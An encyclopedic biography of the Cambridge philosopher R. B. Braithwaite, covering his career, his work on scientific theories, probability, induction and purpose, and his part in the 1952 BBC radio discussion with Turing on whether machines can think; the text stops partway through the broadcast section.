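# R. B. Braithwaite: Cambridge philosopher of science, probability and decision theory

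## Career at King's College and in Cambridge philosophy

Richard Bevan Braithwaite (1900–1990) was an English philosopher who spent his working life at King's College, Cambridge. He worked mainly on the philosophy of science, asking what a scientific theory is, what a statement of probability means, and whether anything justifies induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. His reputation rests mostly on one book, *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and on a 1954 lecture that applied the mathematical theory of games to ethics. He also has a small place in the history of computing because he led a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 in which Alan Turing and two others argued about whether machines can think. He was then a 51-year-old lecturer and had not yet published the book, given the lecture or become a professor.

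### Posts, honours and students

Braithwaite came from a Quaker family in Banbury and attended the Quaker schools Sidcot and Bootham. He was a conscientious objector in the First World War and served in the Friends' Ambulance Unit. He entered King's in 1919 and first read mathematics, becoming a wrangler in 1922 by taking a first in the final part of the Mathematical Tripos, Cambridge's honours examination in the subject. The next year he took a first in moral sciences, as Cambridge then called philosophy and the subjects taught with it. King's made him a fellow in 1924, and he remained one until he died.

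Sources differ on his lecturing posts. According to King's College, Cambridge's archive catalogue, *The Papers of Richard Bevan Braithwaite* (2001), he became University Lecturer in Moral Sciences in 1928. Some biographical accounts instead list him as a lecturer from 1934 to 1953. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls him Sidgwick Lecturer at the time of the broadcast. He probably held two posts, as C. D. Broad, a philosopher some years his senior, had done. According to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*, Broad held an ordinary lectureship in moral science from 1926, then the Sidgwick Lectureship from 1931 until 1933, when he became Knightbridge Professor of Moral Philosophy. That left the Sidgwick post vacant just before 1934. Braithwaite was therefore probably university lecturer from 1928 and Sidgwick Lecturer from 1934, though the 1934 move is inferred from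 the vacancy.

Braithwaite succeeded Broad again in 1953, when Broad gave up the Knightbridge chair of Moral Philosophy, and held it until 1967. "Moral" means ethical in the chair's title, though not in "moral sciences". Braithwaite thought he knew rather little about ethics, and in his inaugural lecture he applied game theory, which he did know, to the subject.

By then he had already led two of the main British philosophical societies. Achinstein (1967, 2005), in *Braithwaite, Richard Bevan (1900–1990)*, lists him as president of the Mind Association in 1946 and of the Aristotelian Society in 1946–47. The British Academy elected him a Fellow in 1957. After retiring, he lectured on game theory as a visiting professor at Johns Hopkins University, where he encouraged a student, Alexander Rosenberg, to apply the approach of *Scientific Explanation* to economics.

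Braithwaite's doctoral students included Stephan Körner and Imre Lakatos, who both became well-known philosophers. Lakatos took a leading part in the dispute of the 1960s and 1970s over how scientists choose between rival theories.

Braithwaite's most cited work outside the philosophy of science is his 1955 lecture *An Empiricist's View of the Nature of Religious Belief*. By then he had moved from the Quakers to the Church of England. He argued that someone who makes a religious assertion is declaring an intention to live by a certain policy. As Achinstein explains, a religious assertion differs from a purely moral one because the believer connects the policy with a set of stories that have factual content. The stories may help the believer keep the resolution, but on Braithwaite's view they do not logically justify it.

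### Moore, Keynes and Ramsey

The range of Braithwaite's work is less surprising given his training in moral sciences, a broad subject at Cambridge. The university introduced an examination in it in 1848, alongside one in natural sciences. The examination originally covered moral philosophy, political economy, modern history, jurisprudence and English law, with "moral" used in the broad sense of *mores*, human customs and institutions. Philosophy later became the core, but the broad sense survived. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes could still call economics a branch of the moral sciences. A mathematician who turned to philosophy at Cambridge could therefore still work on probability and economics.

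G. E. Moore, one of the founders of analytic philosophy, was Braithwaite's academic adviser, but it is hard to identify a doctrine that Braithwaite took from him. Keynes more clearly influenced Braithwaite, by giving him a problem to work on. In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between propositions, a kind of partial entailment. Induction would then have its own logic, because anyone who grasped this relation between the evidence and a hypothesis could tell, without further experience, how far the evidence supported the hypothesis.

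Braithwaite introduced Keynes to Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), the critic who did most damage to this theory. Ramsey was then a mathematics undergraduate at Trinity, and published some of his objections before he was nineteen. Mellor (1995) tells the story in *F. P. Ramsey*, with recollections that Braithwaite recorded for a radio programme in 1978. Ramsey's basic objection was that the relations Keynes described do not seem to exist. Keynes gave up the theory and encouraged King's to make Ramsey a fellow, which the college did in 1924, the year Braithwaite also became a fellow.

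Ramsey's replacement came in "Truth and Probability", a paper of 1926. He took probability as the strength of a person's belief and looked for a way to measure it. The difficulty is that people act on beliefs and desires together. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may expect sunshine, or may not mind getting wet. Ramsey separated the two by considering choices between gambles. He first looked for a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake and believes exactly as strongly as its negation. Such a proposition works like a fair coin, and preferences among bets on it give a scale of utility, a number *u* for how much the person wants each outcome. Now suppose the person prefers A to B, and is indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble that yields A if *p* is true and B if it is false. The strength of the belief in *p* is then

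(*u*(C) − *u*(B)) / (*u*(A) − *u*(B)).

If A has utility 10, B has 0 and C has 7, the person believes *p* to degree 0.7. Economists and statisticians adopted this approach only much later, after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory in 1944 and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

Ramsey died in January 1930, aged twenty-six, leaving much of his work unpublished. Braithwaite edited this work, together with Ramsey's published papers, as *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931). This may well be Braithwaite's most important service to philosophy apart from his own writing. The volume included "Truth and Probability", so Ramsey's theory of probability was available from 1931.

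Hardly anyone took up Ramsey's work, and Braithwaite blamed himself in part. He told Mellor that he had found the ideas very interesting, but that Wittgenstein had just come back to Cambridge and everyone there spent ten years "trying to digest Wittgenstein". Mellor comments that Braithwaite might usefully have spent some of those years digesting Ramsey. That seems fair, since few people were better equipped to do it, though Mellor attributes the neglect more to the work's originality and difficulty and to Ramsey's unassertive manner. Braithwaite did not adopt Ramsey's view later either. His theory of probability in *Scientific Explanation* is about frequencies, unlike Keynes's and Ramsey's.

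He did adopt Ramsey's view of theories. A theoretical term, such as "electron", refers to something that nobody can directly observe. Bertrand Russell and others had wanted to define such terms by observations such as pointer readings, sparks and electric shocks. Braithwaite explained in the 1978 programme that Ramsey rejected this because a term defined by the observations it already explains can mean nothing more, so physicists could not extend it to new cases. But physics had grown through such extensions. Maxwell built a unified theory from notions developed for electricity and magnetism, and physicists then used that theory to explain light.

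Ramsey proposed to treat the whole theory as one long sentence. In a theory about electrons and observable events, T(electron, observables), he replaced "electron" with a variable, which gives "there is some *x* such that T(*x*, observables)". Braithwaite compared this to a fairy tale that begins "Once upon a time there was a frog which …", except that a physicist believes the story. On this view, "electron" has no meaning apart from the story, and no one can judge a single line of it alone. By 1978 Braithwaite had published his own book defending theoretical terms because they let a theory grow, so his account is at least as good a guide to what he learned from Ramsey as to what Ramsey intended in 1929.

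### The Moral Sciences Club

Ramsey first read "Truth and Probability" to the Cambridge University Moral Sciences Club, where much of the philosophy of this period was first presented. Students founded the club in 1878. By Braithwaite's time, students and teachers met in the evening in someone's college rooms to hear a paper and argue about it, with a chairman to keep order. Meetings usually lasted one and a half to three hours, according to Klagge (2019), who examined the surviving minutes from Wittgenstein's years for *The Wittgenstein Lectures, Revisited*. The secretaries were students, a custom that the University of Cambridge's *The Moral Sciences Club (A Short History)* traces to the club's founding.

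Wittgenstein dominated the club for much of the time between 1929 and 1947. Broad stopped attending, and introduced a rule that let a speaker "star" a meeting to keep senior members out. Braithwaite stayed, and went to some of Wittgenstein's lectures. On 7 February 1930 he read the club a paper about time. He quoted poetry in it, and Klagge reports, at second hand, a student's diary entry saying that Wittgenstein mopped his brow in anguish. Fania Pascal, another member, remembered a paper of Braithwaite's that Wittgenstein seemed to tear to pieces and then, to general amazement, approved, or at least let pass. In 1933 Braithwaite published an account of how Wittgenstein's views had changed since the *Tractatus*, his book of the early 1920s, and Wittgenstein objected to it vigorously.

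The roles Klagge documents for Braithwaite are modest. He often lent his rooms, and he chaired for one evening, on 22 February 1945, when Wittgenstein opened a discussion. The elected chairman in the early 1940s was Wittgenstein, who had replaced Moore.

### Turing at King's

Turing came up to King's in October 1931 to read mathematics, when Braithwaite had been a fellow for seven years. On 1 December 1933, still an undergraduate, Turing read a paper on mathematics and logic to the Moral Sciences Club. According to the minutes, he argued that a purely "logistic" view of mathematics was inadequate, because mathematical propositions have several interpretations and the logistic one is only one of them. Russell and Whitehead held the logistic view, that mathematics is an elaboration of logic. Ramsey's 1925 paper "The Foundations of Mathematics" had been the most developed attempt to make this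 view work, and Braithwaite had published it in book form two years before Turing's talk.

Braithwaite signed these minutes, but his signature is weak evidence that he wrote them. The student secretary normally wrote the minutes, and the club had them read out and adopted at the following meeting. Braithwaite may have signed only to confirm them.

Turing became a fellow of King's in March 1935, at twenty-two, with a dissertation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* places in probability theory, one of Braithwaite's own subjects. The next year he published "On Computable Numbers", which introduced the abstract computing machine now named after him. In a letter home from Princeton dated 22 February, Turing (1937) mentioned that Braithwaite had asked for a reprint, which Turing's mother identified as "On Computable Numbers". The second half of the paper had come out only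 on 23 December, and in the same letter Turing was disappointed by its reception in Princeton. The request shows that Braithwaite knew of Turing's work on computation fifteen years before they discussed thinking machines on the radio, but not whether he worked through the paper or what he made of it.

### The evening of the poker

The club's most famous meeting took place in Braithwaite's rooms, on staircase H of the Gibbs Building at King's, in October 1946. The speaker was Karl Popper, a philosopher of science from the London School of Economics. The quarrel began with the invitation. In May 1945 Wittgenstein had persuaded the club to send all speakers a standard letter asking them for a short paper or a few opening remarks "stating some philosophical puzzle". Popper believed that philosophy has real problems and not just puzzles about language, so he read the letter as taking sides and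 opened by saying so.

According to the minutes, he then criticised Wittgenstein's school for never getting past preliminaries. In the discussion he struggled to give an example of a problem beyond these preliminaries, and some of the audience thought the examples he gave belonged to pure mathematics or sociology. The secretary, Wasfi Hijab, noted an unusual "spirit of controversy" but did not mention a poker.

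Popper wrote in his autobiography that Wittgenstein brandished a poker and demanded an example of a moral rule. Popper replied, "Not to threaten visiting speakers with pokers," and Wittgenstein threw the poker down and stormed out. The University of Cambridge retells this version. Others attributed the line to Russell, who was in the room, and one rumour had Popper and Wittgenstein both armed and coming to blows. Smithsonian magazine's *Wittgenstein's Ghost* suggests that Wittgenstein may have waved the poker only for emphasis. In a letter written two days later and quoted by Klagge, Wittgenstein called the evening "a lousy meeting" and Popper an ass, and said he had attended from 8:30 to 11. Those are the hours of a full meeting, so they fit badly with an angry exit halfway through, although he could have walked out near the end. Most of the stories agree that Wittgenstein handled a poker,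 but the evidence for the threat and the timing of Popper's reply depends much more heavily on Popper's own account.

Sources disagree about the date of the meeting and who chaired it. The minutes give 26 October, and the University of Cambridge's history follows them. But Wittgenstein wrote that the meeting was on Friday, which was the 25th, and Davis (2002), in *The Philosophical Poker*, and most others accept that date. Klagge puts Braithwaite in the chair, but the minutes list Wittgenstein as chairman, and they are the better evidence because the secretary wrote them for the club's own use. On that evidence, Braithwaite was the host but not the chairman. He also owned the poker, which later disappeared.

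On 29 May 1947 Braithwaite moved that the club should in future hear one or two long papers each term, with a prepared reply. This went against Wittgenstein's preference for short papers, which he had pressed on the club, on and off, since 1912. The motion passed by 16 votes to 12, for a year's trial. Klagge finds no sign that Wittgenstein came to another meeting.

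## Scientific Explanation: theories, probability, induction and purpose

*Scientific Explanation* (1953) grew out of the Tarner Lectures, which Braithwaite gave at Trinity College in 1946, so he had worked on its main subjects for years before he discussed thinking machines with Turing on the radio in 1952. L. J. Russell and R. J. Hirst published early reviews of the book in 1954. In 1957 Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher who worked on many of the same problems, discussed it over some twenty pages in the *Philosophical Review*.

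### Theories and models

Braithwaite took a scientific theory to be a deductive system in which testable lower-level hypotheses follow logically from higher-level ones. He held that to explain a law is to derive it from higher-level laws. Suppose the highest hypothesis is that a body falling freely near the Earth accelerates at 32 feet per second per second. It follows that a body dropped from rest falls 16*t*² feet in *t* seconds, which is 16 feet in one second and 64 feet in two. Anyone with a clock and a measuring tape can test these two predictions. The hypothesis about acceleration explains them, and Newton's law of gravitation, together with the Earth's mass and size, explains that hypothesis in the same way.

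Every term in this example stands for something measurable. Theories in physics often begin instead with theoretical terms such as "electron" or "field". Braithwaite explained how these terms get their meaning by first treating the theory as a calculus, a set of formulas with no meaning attached. The physicist then gives a direct meaning only to the formulas at the bottom, which state testable generalisations. The formulas at the top get their meaning indirectly, and only in part, from the testable formulas that follow from them. Braithwaite was building on Ramsey's work. However, Psillos (2009), in *Ramsey's Ramsey-sentences*, credits Braithwaite with only "some use" of Ramsey's paper "Theories", and thinks that the philosopher Carl Hempel was the first to give the paper proper recognition, in 1958.

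According to Achinstein, Braithwaite's main contribution was his close study of the postulates at the top, which he divided into two kinds. The kinetic theory of gases has both. Campbellian hypotheses, which he named after the physicist Norman Campbell, contain only theoretical terms. In the kinetic theory they state that a gas consists of *N* molecules of mass *m*, which move freely except when they hit each other or the walls, and which obey Newton's laws when they do. Nobody can test this as it stands. Dictionary axioms connect the theoretical terms with observable ones. Here they state that the pressure *p* of the gas is the momentum its molecules deliver to each unit area of wall per second, and that its temperature is proportional to their average kinetic energy. From all this a physicist can derive

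*pV* = ⅓ *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩,

where *V* is the volume and ⟨*v*²⟩ the average of the squared speeds. At a constant temperature the right-hand side stays the same, so pressure times volume is constant. This is Boyle's law, which anyone can test with a gauge and a piston.

Like Ramsey, Braithwaite valued theoretical terms because they make a theory easier to extend. The meaning of "molecule" was partly open, so physicists could connect the same molecules with viscosity and diffusion. But Braithwaite saw no special advantage in Campbellian hypotheses. He argued that, for at least some systems, the same testable consequences follow from identificatory axioms alone. These are dictionary axioms that equate a single observable term with a theoretical expression, as when a physicist identifies a colour with certain wavelengths of light. This argument weakens the case for Campbellian hypotheses less than it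 seems to, because it concerns the consequences a theory already has, while Braithwaite valued theoretical terms for consequences that physicists have yet to find.

David Lewis later challenged the common view that new theoretical terms cannot be defined. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) he gave a general method for defining them using terms that people already understand. These terms need not refer to observations, so Lewis's method does not return to the definitions by pointer readings that Ramsey and Braithwaite had rejected.

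Teachers often explain the kinetic theory by comparing molecules to billiard balls. For Braithwaite, the billiard balls are a model, a second interpretation of the theory's calculus in which the same formulas describe billiard balls. Every formula, including those at the top, then has a direct meaning because people know what billiard balls are. Frigg explains in *Models and Theories* that Braithwaite thought models help scientists explore a theory's implications and extend it to new cases. Models can also prove a calculus consistent, since contradictory formulas could not all be true of the same things. But he did not think a theory needs a model, and he warned that "the price of the employment of models is eternal vigilance". Only the features that come from the shared formulas carry over to molecules. A molecule bounces off a wall at the angle at which it arrived, as a billiard ball does,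 but it has no colour or painted number.

In the 1960s Marshall Spector and Achinstein objected that this definition is far too broad. The theories of sound and of electric circuits share a formal structure, so each would be a model of the other, and Spector did not think physicists would accept that. Both critics wanted a model to have some physical similarity to what it models. Frigg replies that philosophers like Braithwaite would not have been impressed, because they were not trying to describe how scientists use the word. This reply defends Hempel and Rudolf Carnap, who thought models dispensable aids, better than it defends Braithwaite. He valued models partly because they help to extend theories, and shared formulas alone give little reason to expect that an extension will be true.

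Philosophers now class Braithwaite's account as a version of the syntactic view, on which a theory is a set of sentences that can be axiomatised. Many later philosophers preferred the semantic view, which analyses theories through mathematical models. They kept the logical idea of a model as something that makes a set of formulas true, but made it central, whereas Braithwaite had treated it as an optional aid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* also describes a pragmatic view, whose supporters look for much of a theory's structure in scientific practice and do not require it to fit the syntactic or semantic view.

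### Probability and the rejection rule

Probability statements are hard to fit into a deductive system because no observation contradicts them. A single white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but the hypothesis that a child has a 0.51 probability of being a boy is logically consistent with finding 503 boys among 1,000 children, or none, or 1,000. It is then unclear what information about the world the hypothesis gives.

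Braithwaite first explained what a probability statement means. He imagined 1,000 sets of 100 children, each containing 51 boys, and someone who picks one child from every set. The 1,000 children actually observed, 503 of them boys, correspond to one such selection. Probability on this account is a proportion in a finite set. Braithwaite added a rejection rule, which fixes how far the observed frequency may differ from the stated probability before people reject the statement. He claimed that this rule gives the statement its empirical meaning.

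One can build such a rule on Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem about how far averages stray. Suppose there are *n* sets, each with a proportion *p* of boys. Of all the possible ways to pick one child from each set, at most a fraction *k* give a proportion of boys that differs from *p* by

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nk*))

or more. With *p* = 0.51, *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 0.05, this comes to about 0.071. The observed proportion is 0.503, only 0.007 away, so the statement stands. Under this rule people would give it up if they found 439 boys or fewer, or 581 or more. The permitted gap shrinks as the evidence grows. If 50.3% of a million children were boys, the gap would be about 0.002, and the rule would reject 0.51.

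The inequality comes from counting selections, so the rule does not assume the idea of probability it is supposed to explain. But counting cannot rule out that the children actually observed are one of the rare selections. Braithwaite had to adopt a rule because no proof was possible.

Logic cannot fix the value of *k* either. With *k* = 0.01, the permitted gap for 1,000 children is about 0.158, so people would keep the statement even if only 400 of them were boys. A smaller *k* means that people reject fewer true hypotheses but keep more false ones. Braithwaite held that the choice depends on what people want the hypothesis for and how much they value the possible consequences of adopting it. This creates a difficulty for his claim that the rule gives the statement its meaning, because two scientists who choose different rules for different purposes would then seem to mean different things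 by "0.51". It seems better to say that the rule governs the use of a statement whose meaning they already share.

Braithwaite's rule resembles the statistical tests of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who also judged a rule by how rarely it would lead people into error. Ian Hacking returned to the connection in "The Theory of Probable Inference: Neyman, Peirce and Braithwaite", his essay for a 1980 volume in Braithwaite's honour. Mayo (1992) lists Hacking's 1965 book among the philosophical critics of Neyman–Pearson testing but tells readers to compare the 1980 essay, which suggests Hacking had become more sympathetic.

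### Choosing among the survivors

The same evidence may leave several hypotheses unrejected. Suppose four out of 20 machines of a new type break down in a year, and an engineer is considering two hypotheses, yearly failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. With *k* = 0.05, the permitted gaps are 0.3 and about 0.46. The observed frequency, 0.2, is only 0.1 away from each hypothesis, so neither is rejected.

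Braithwaite's answer was a maximin rule that he called a prudential policy. One works out the expected value of accepting each hypothesis, both if it is true and if a rival is true, and accepts the one whose worst result is best. Suppose the owner of another such machine would lose £1,000 if it failed, and can insure against the loss for £220. An owner who accepts 0.1 as the probability of failure will not insure, and one who accepts 0.3 will.

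| Hypothesis accepted | Expected value if 0.1 is true | Expected value if 0.3 is true | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (no insurance) | −£100 | −£300 | −£300 |
| 0.3 (insurance) | −£220 | −£220 | −£220 |

Under maximin, the owner should accept 0.3. The rule doesn't require weighting the columns by how probable each hypothesis is, though that might seem more natural. On a frequency theory, it is hard to say what the probability of a hypothesis would be, since a hypothesis is simply true or false.

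The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general policy. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, discussed the statistician Abraham Wald's version, which compared the choice to a game against a Nature that wants the experimenter to lose. In the table, an owner who thought the 0.1 hypothesis more than 40% likely would expect to do better without insurance. Under maximin, the owner should still buy it, however confident they are, as long as neither hypothesis has been rejected. Jeffrey agreed that extreme caution is sometimes sensible, but noted that nobody had said when.

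Jeffrey also objected to the idea that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. He attributed to Braithwaite, C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner the argument that scientists must make value judgements, because they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough given how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey replied that the seriousness of a mistake depends on what someone is going to do. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe may be good enough for inoculating monkeys but not children, and neither use is part of the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus". The same problem arises with the machines. An owner who would lose only £500 faces expected losses of £50 or £150 without insurance, so under maximin this owner should accept 0.1. The two owners have the same evidence and follow the same policy, but accept incompatible hypotheses. Jeffrey concluded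 that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

This seems right about the machines, where Braithwaite's method gives good reasons for buying insurance but no reason to believe that the failure rate is 0.3. But Jeffrey's alternative needs a satisfactory account of how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence, which he admitted was a serious difficulty. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who states a probability also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey also noted that Braithwaite was more careful than Rudner, because Braithwaite applied the argument only to ordinary statistical inferences, not to every scientific law.

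Philosophers still debate the argument, now called "inductive risk". Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, thinks that its recent defenders have neither refuted Jeffrey nor answered Isaac Levi. Levi objected that values bear on decisions about how to act, while a scientist as such only has to decide what to believe.

### The defence of induction

All these methods assume that observed cases are a guide to unobserved ones. David Hume had asked in the eighteenth century what justifies this assumption. Braithwaite asked what justifies induction by simple enumeration, the policy of accepting a generalisation because people have observed many instances of it and no exceptions. He defended the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's answer that the policy has worked in many cases in the past and therefore will continue to work. Philosophers had usually dismissed this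 argument as viciously circular because it relies on the policy it is meant to justify.

Braithwaite replied by distinguishing between believing something and believing it reasonably. Consider someone who believes that the policy works in general but has no good grounds for this yet, and who reasonably believes that it has worked in the past. This person uses the policy as a rule of inference to conclude from its past record that it works in general, and now believes the conclusion reasonably. The argument would be viciously circular if it required a reasonable belief in the conclusion at the start, but Braithwaite claimed that a mere belief was enough.

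The argument has some content because it could have led to the opposite conclusion. If the policy had usually failed, anyone who applied it to its own record would have had to conclude that it would keep failing. Coburn (1961), in *Braithwaite's Inductive Justification of Induction*, described the argument as apparently the most carefully constructed attempt to justify induction inductively, but held that it was deficient and the whole approach misguided.

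One serious difficulty is that a bad rule can pass a similar test. Suppose someone follows a policy of counter-induction, and expects whatever has usually happened to stop happening. This policy has mostly failed, so by its own standard it should start to succeed. If merely believing a rule is enough to begin with, the counter-inductivist can also move from a reasonable belief about the past to a supposedly reasonable belief in the rule. Braithwaite could answer that ordinary induction has a good record and counter-induction a bad one. But a good record is a reason to trust a policy only if the past is a guide to the future, which is what Hume questioned. The argument therefore shows that people who already rely on induction can do so consistently, but it gives someone who doubts induction no reason to start relying on it.

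### Purposes and causes

Explanations by purpose seem to put the cause after the effect. If a swallow flies south to reach a warmer place, its arrival appears to explain its earlier flight. Braithwaite discussed this problem in his 1946 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, published as *Teleological Explanation* (1947), and again in *Scientific Explanation*.

Deliberate human action is the easier case, because a person's intention to reach a goal comes before the action and can cause it. For behaviour without a conscious intention, Braithwaite relied on plasticity. The state of the swallow and its surroundings sets off a chain of causes and effects, and a change in the wind sets off a different chain. The behaviour is goal-directed if the chains lead to the same end in a range of circumstances. Each chain consists of ordinary causes that come before their effects, so the end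 does not cause anything. Talking about the goal is still useful, because someone who has seen swallows arrive in many kinds of weather can predict that they will arrive again without knowing how their bodies will adjust on the way.

This definition does not mention minds or living things, so it covers machines that correct their own errors. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees whether it starts at 10 or at 15, and keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window. On Braithwaite's account this is literally goal-directed behaviour. More than five years before the broadcast, he therefore had a way to attribute goals to machines without having to hold that they think.

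Plasticity also covers things that hardly anyone would call goal-directed. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Treating plasticity as a matter of degree would not help much, since the marble can start from any point in the bowl. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines several attempts to exclude such cases, most of them based on the work of Nagel, who had reviewed Braithwaite's book. Nagel also required persistence, meaning that the system adjusts when pushed off course. The kidneys and muscles do this when they keep the water content of the blood near 90%, but so does the marble after a nudge. Nagel further required that independent variables control the behaviour. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism independently pull it back to rest, yet adding a magnet does not give a pendulum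 a goal. Bedau concludes that such accounts fail because they leave out values. Braithwaite had given values a role in accepting statistical hypotheses, but his definition of goal-directed behaviour does not mention them.

Philosophers of biology lost interest in goals later in the century and turned to functions. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, suggests that this was partly because cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, became less prominent, and partly because biologists talk about functions constantly but seldom about goals. A behaviour's goal can differ from its function. Some plankton move up and down each day in a way that keeps the light around them fairly constant, but the behaviour probably evolved because of something that varies with light, such as the danger from predators. Okasha also questions whether goal-directedness is an objective feature of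 nature, which earlier writers had largely taken for granted.

More demanding accounts have kept plasticity as one requirement. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a system to compensate for disturbances or switch strategies, but also to start the action in relation to a goal, and they tie goals to how the system maintains itself. A thermostat does not maintain itself, so it would probably not qualify.

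## The 1952 BBC discussion on whether machines can think

The BBC recorded a discussion called "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" in London on 10 January 1952. Copeland calls Braithwaite the anchor man. The other three speakers came from Manchester, which had one of the first British computers. They were Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, who had largely started the university's computer project, and the neurosurgeon Sir Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC broadcast the discussion on the evening of 14 January on the Third Programme, its national network for intellectual and cultural broadcasts, and repeated it on 23 January.

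The Third Programme's audience was small. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, gives an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a typical broadcast in 1949, and about 1 per cent of the radio audience in the early 1950s. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied Turing's radio scripts, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that the BBC put Turing's audience at about 100,000. Of the listeners the BBC polled, 54 per cent rated the discussion A or A+. One listener thought it sad to hear such learned men waste 45 minutes, and several complained that nobody had defined thinking.

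No sound recording of the discussion seems to survive. Jones (2002), in *Pioneers on the air*, reports that no recordings exist of the BBC's computer broadcasts from 1946 to 1956, and according to The Aperiodical (2018) every recording of Turing has been lost. The Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/6* consists of two undated typescripts, and the BBC's archive holds the final script.

The speakers read from prepared scripts, as was usual on the Third Programme. Proudfoot says all four changed the original script before the broadcast, Turing most of all. His biggest change was to a passage about how an analogy can "ring the bell" in the brain. That phrase does not appear in the text Copeland published, which comes from a script the BBC had not checked against the broadcast. Copeland's text is therefore probably an earlier draft. It is good evidence of what Braithwaite had prepared, but he may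 have worded some of it differently on air.

### Why the BBC might have chosen him

Surviving BBC memos show that in 1950 a producer, Archibald Clow, advised against using Turing because Turing spoke hesitantly, and that a senior colleague disagreed. Neither Jones nor Proudfoot says why Braithwaite was chosen, so any explanation is an inference.

T. S. Gregory, who produced the discussion, was a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic, and his main interests were philosophy and theology. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, Jones (2016) thinks these interests largely explain why the Third Programme broadcast so much about computers. They would also explain why Gregory wanted a philosopher, though not why he wanted Braithwaite. Two other philosophers, Gilbert Ryle and A. J. Ayer, had spoken on the network in a 1949 series about the physical basis of mind, which Jones lists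 among BBC talks on the subject.

Braithwaite was highly regarded by philosophers. He had led two philosophical societies, given the Tarner Lectures and, in 1950, lectured to the British Academy. Most listeners would not have known this. The BBC (1952) listing for the repeat gave the university posts of the other three speakers but described Braithwaite only as a fellow of King's. The work he is now best known for came later, so it cannot be why he was invited.

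Braithwaite had some experience of radio. In September 1949 the BBC (1949) had billed him, as Sidgwick Lecturer, to review a new book by the philosopher William Kneale. He also belonged to Turing's old college and had known of Turing's work on computation since 1937. He had not been part of the argument that the Manchester speakers had been having for years. Newman and Jefferson appear in the notes of a Manchester seminar of October 1949, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, in which Turing also took part. Jefferson had attacked the idea of thinking machines in a public lecture that June, and Turing had answered him in the journal *Mind* in 1950. It seems most likely that the BBC chose Braithwaite because a philosopher from elsewhere who knew Turing's work was a sensible person to put between them, but no BBC document confirms this.

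### Questions from the chair

Braithwaite speaks thirteen times in Copeland's text. He introduces the subject, asks seven questions, and gives his own views in the other five speeches.

Braithwaite began by admitting that the question might seem too absurd to discuss, because people ordinarily regard thinking as a speciality of humans and perhaps of some higher animals. But he said that the answer depends on what thinking includes and that the word covers many different activities, and he asked Jefferson which of them mattered most. Jefferson answered that thinking was everything the brain does. Turing did not want to define thinking, and proposed a version of the test from his 1950 article. A machine in a distant room gives typewritten answers and tries to pass for a man. It succeeds if it fools a considerable proportion of a jury who are not experts on machines.

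Braithwaite asked whether the questions would have to be sums, or whether he could ask the machine what it had had for breakfast. Because a machine would have to invent a breakfast but could do sums honestly, the answer would settle whether the test was about calculation or about passing for human in any conversation. Turing replied that the jury could ask anything, and that the machine could use tricks such as pausing or making spelling mistakes. When Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing said at least 100 years. In 1950 he had made a weaker prediction, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be wrong about which was the machine at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

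Newman then said that existing machines could solve chess problems or look up trains in a timetable. "Could they do that?" Braithwaite asked, and Newman explained that they could do both by trying every possibility. He also described a simple form of learning. Given a chess problem in which White must force mate in two moves, the machine tries first moves at random. When it finds the right one, it replaces the instruction to choose at random with one to play that move, so the next time it gives the solution at once.

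### Learning and appetites

Braithwaite first stated a view as his own when Turing asked him what he thought about learning. He objected that the others had discussed only learning to solve a particular problem, whereas the most important part of human learning was the ability to learn from experience in general.

Braithwaite said that an engineer can easily build a machine that corrects its own behaviour by feedback, but only in relation to some particular feature of its surroundings. People and animals can adjust to almost any feature, depending on which one they are attending to. They attend to what interests them, and their interests depend largely on their appetites, desires, drives and instincts, which he called "springs of action". A machine that could shift its attention in the same way would therefore seem to need "something corresponding to a set of appetites". If people treated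 it as a domestic pet and spoon-fed it problems, it would not learn as humans do.

A thermostat illustrates the difficulty. It was goal-directed by Braithwaite's 1946 account, but its designer had decided that it would respond only to temperature. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had recently built more versatile machines, the wheeled "tortoises" that Jones describes. They steered towards a light, turned away when close to it, and moved back and forth to free themselves from obstacles. They responded to two features instead of one, but Grey Walter had chosen both.

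Braithwaite made a good case that a general learner needs some way to decide what matters, but he didn't show that this has to be much like hunger or desire. A programmer could give the machine a list of priorities, such as keeping its batteries charged before exploring the room. If such a list counts as "something corresponding to" appetites, Braithwaite was probably right, but his claim was weaker than it seemed. Otherwise, he needed another argument, which he did not give.

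### Analogies and the size of the brain

Newman next raised the invention of new concepts, and Braithwaite asked for an example. Newman chose the general idea of number, which mathematicians reached only after they saw what whole numbers, real numbers and complex numbers had in common. Braithwaite thought a machine could recognise an analogy if someone could state it formally, because a designer could then make the machine look for the same mathematical structure. He based his account of scientific models on this kind of analogy.

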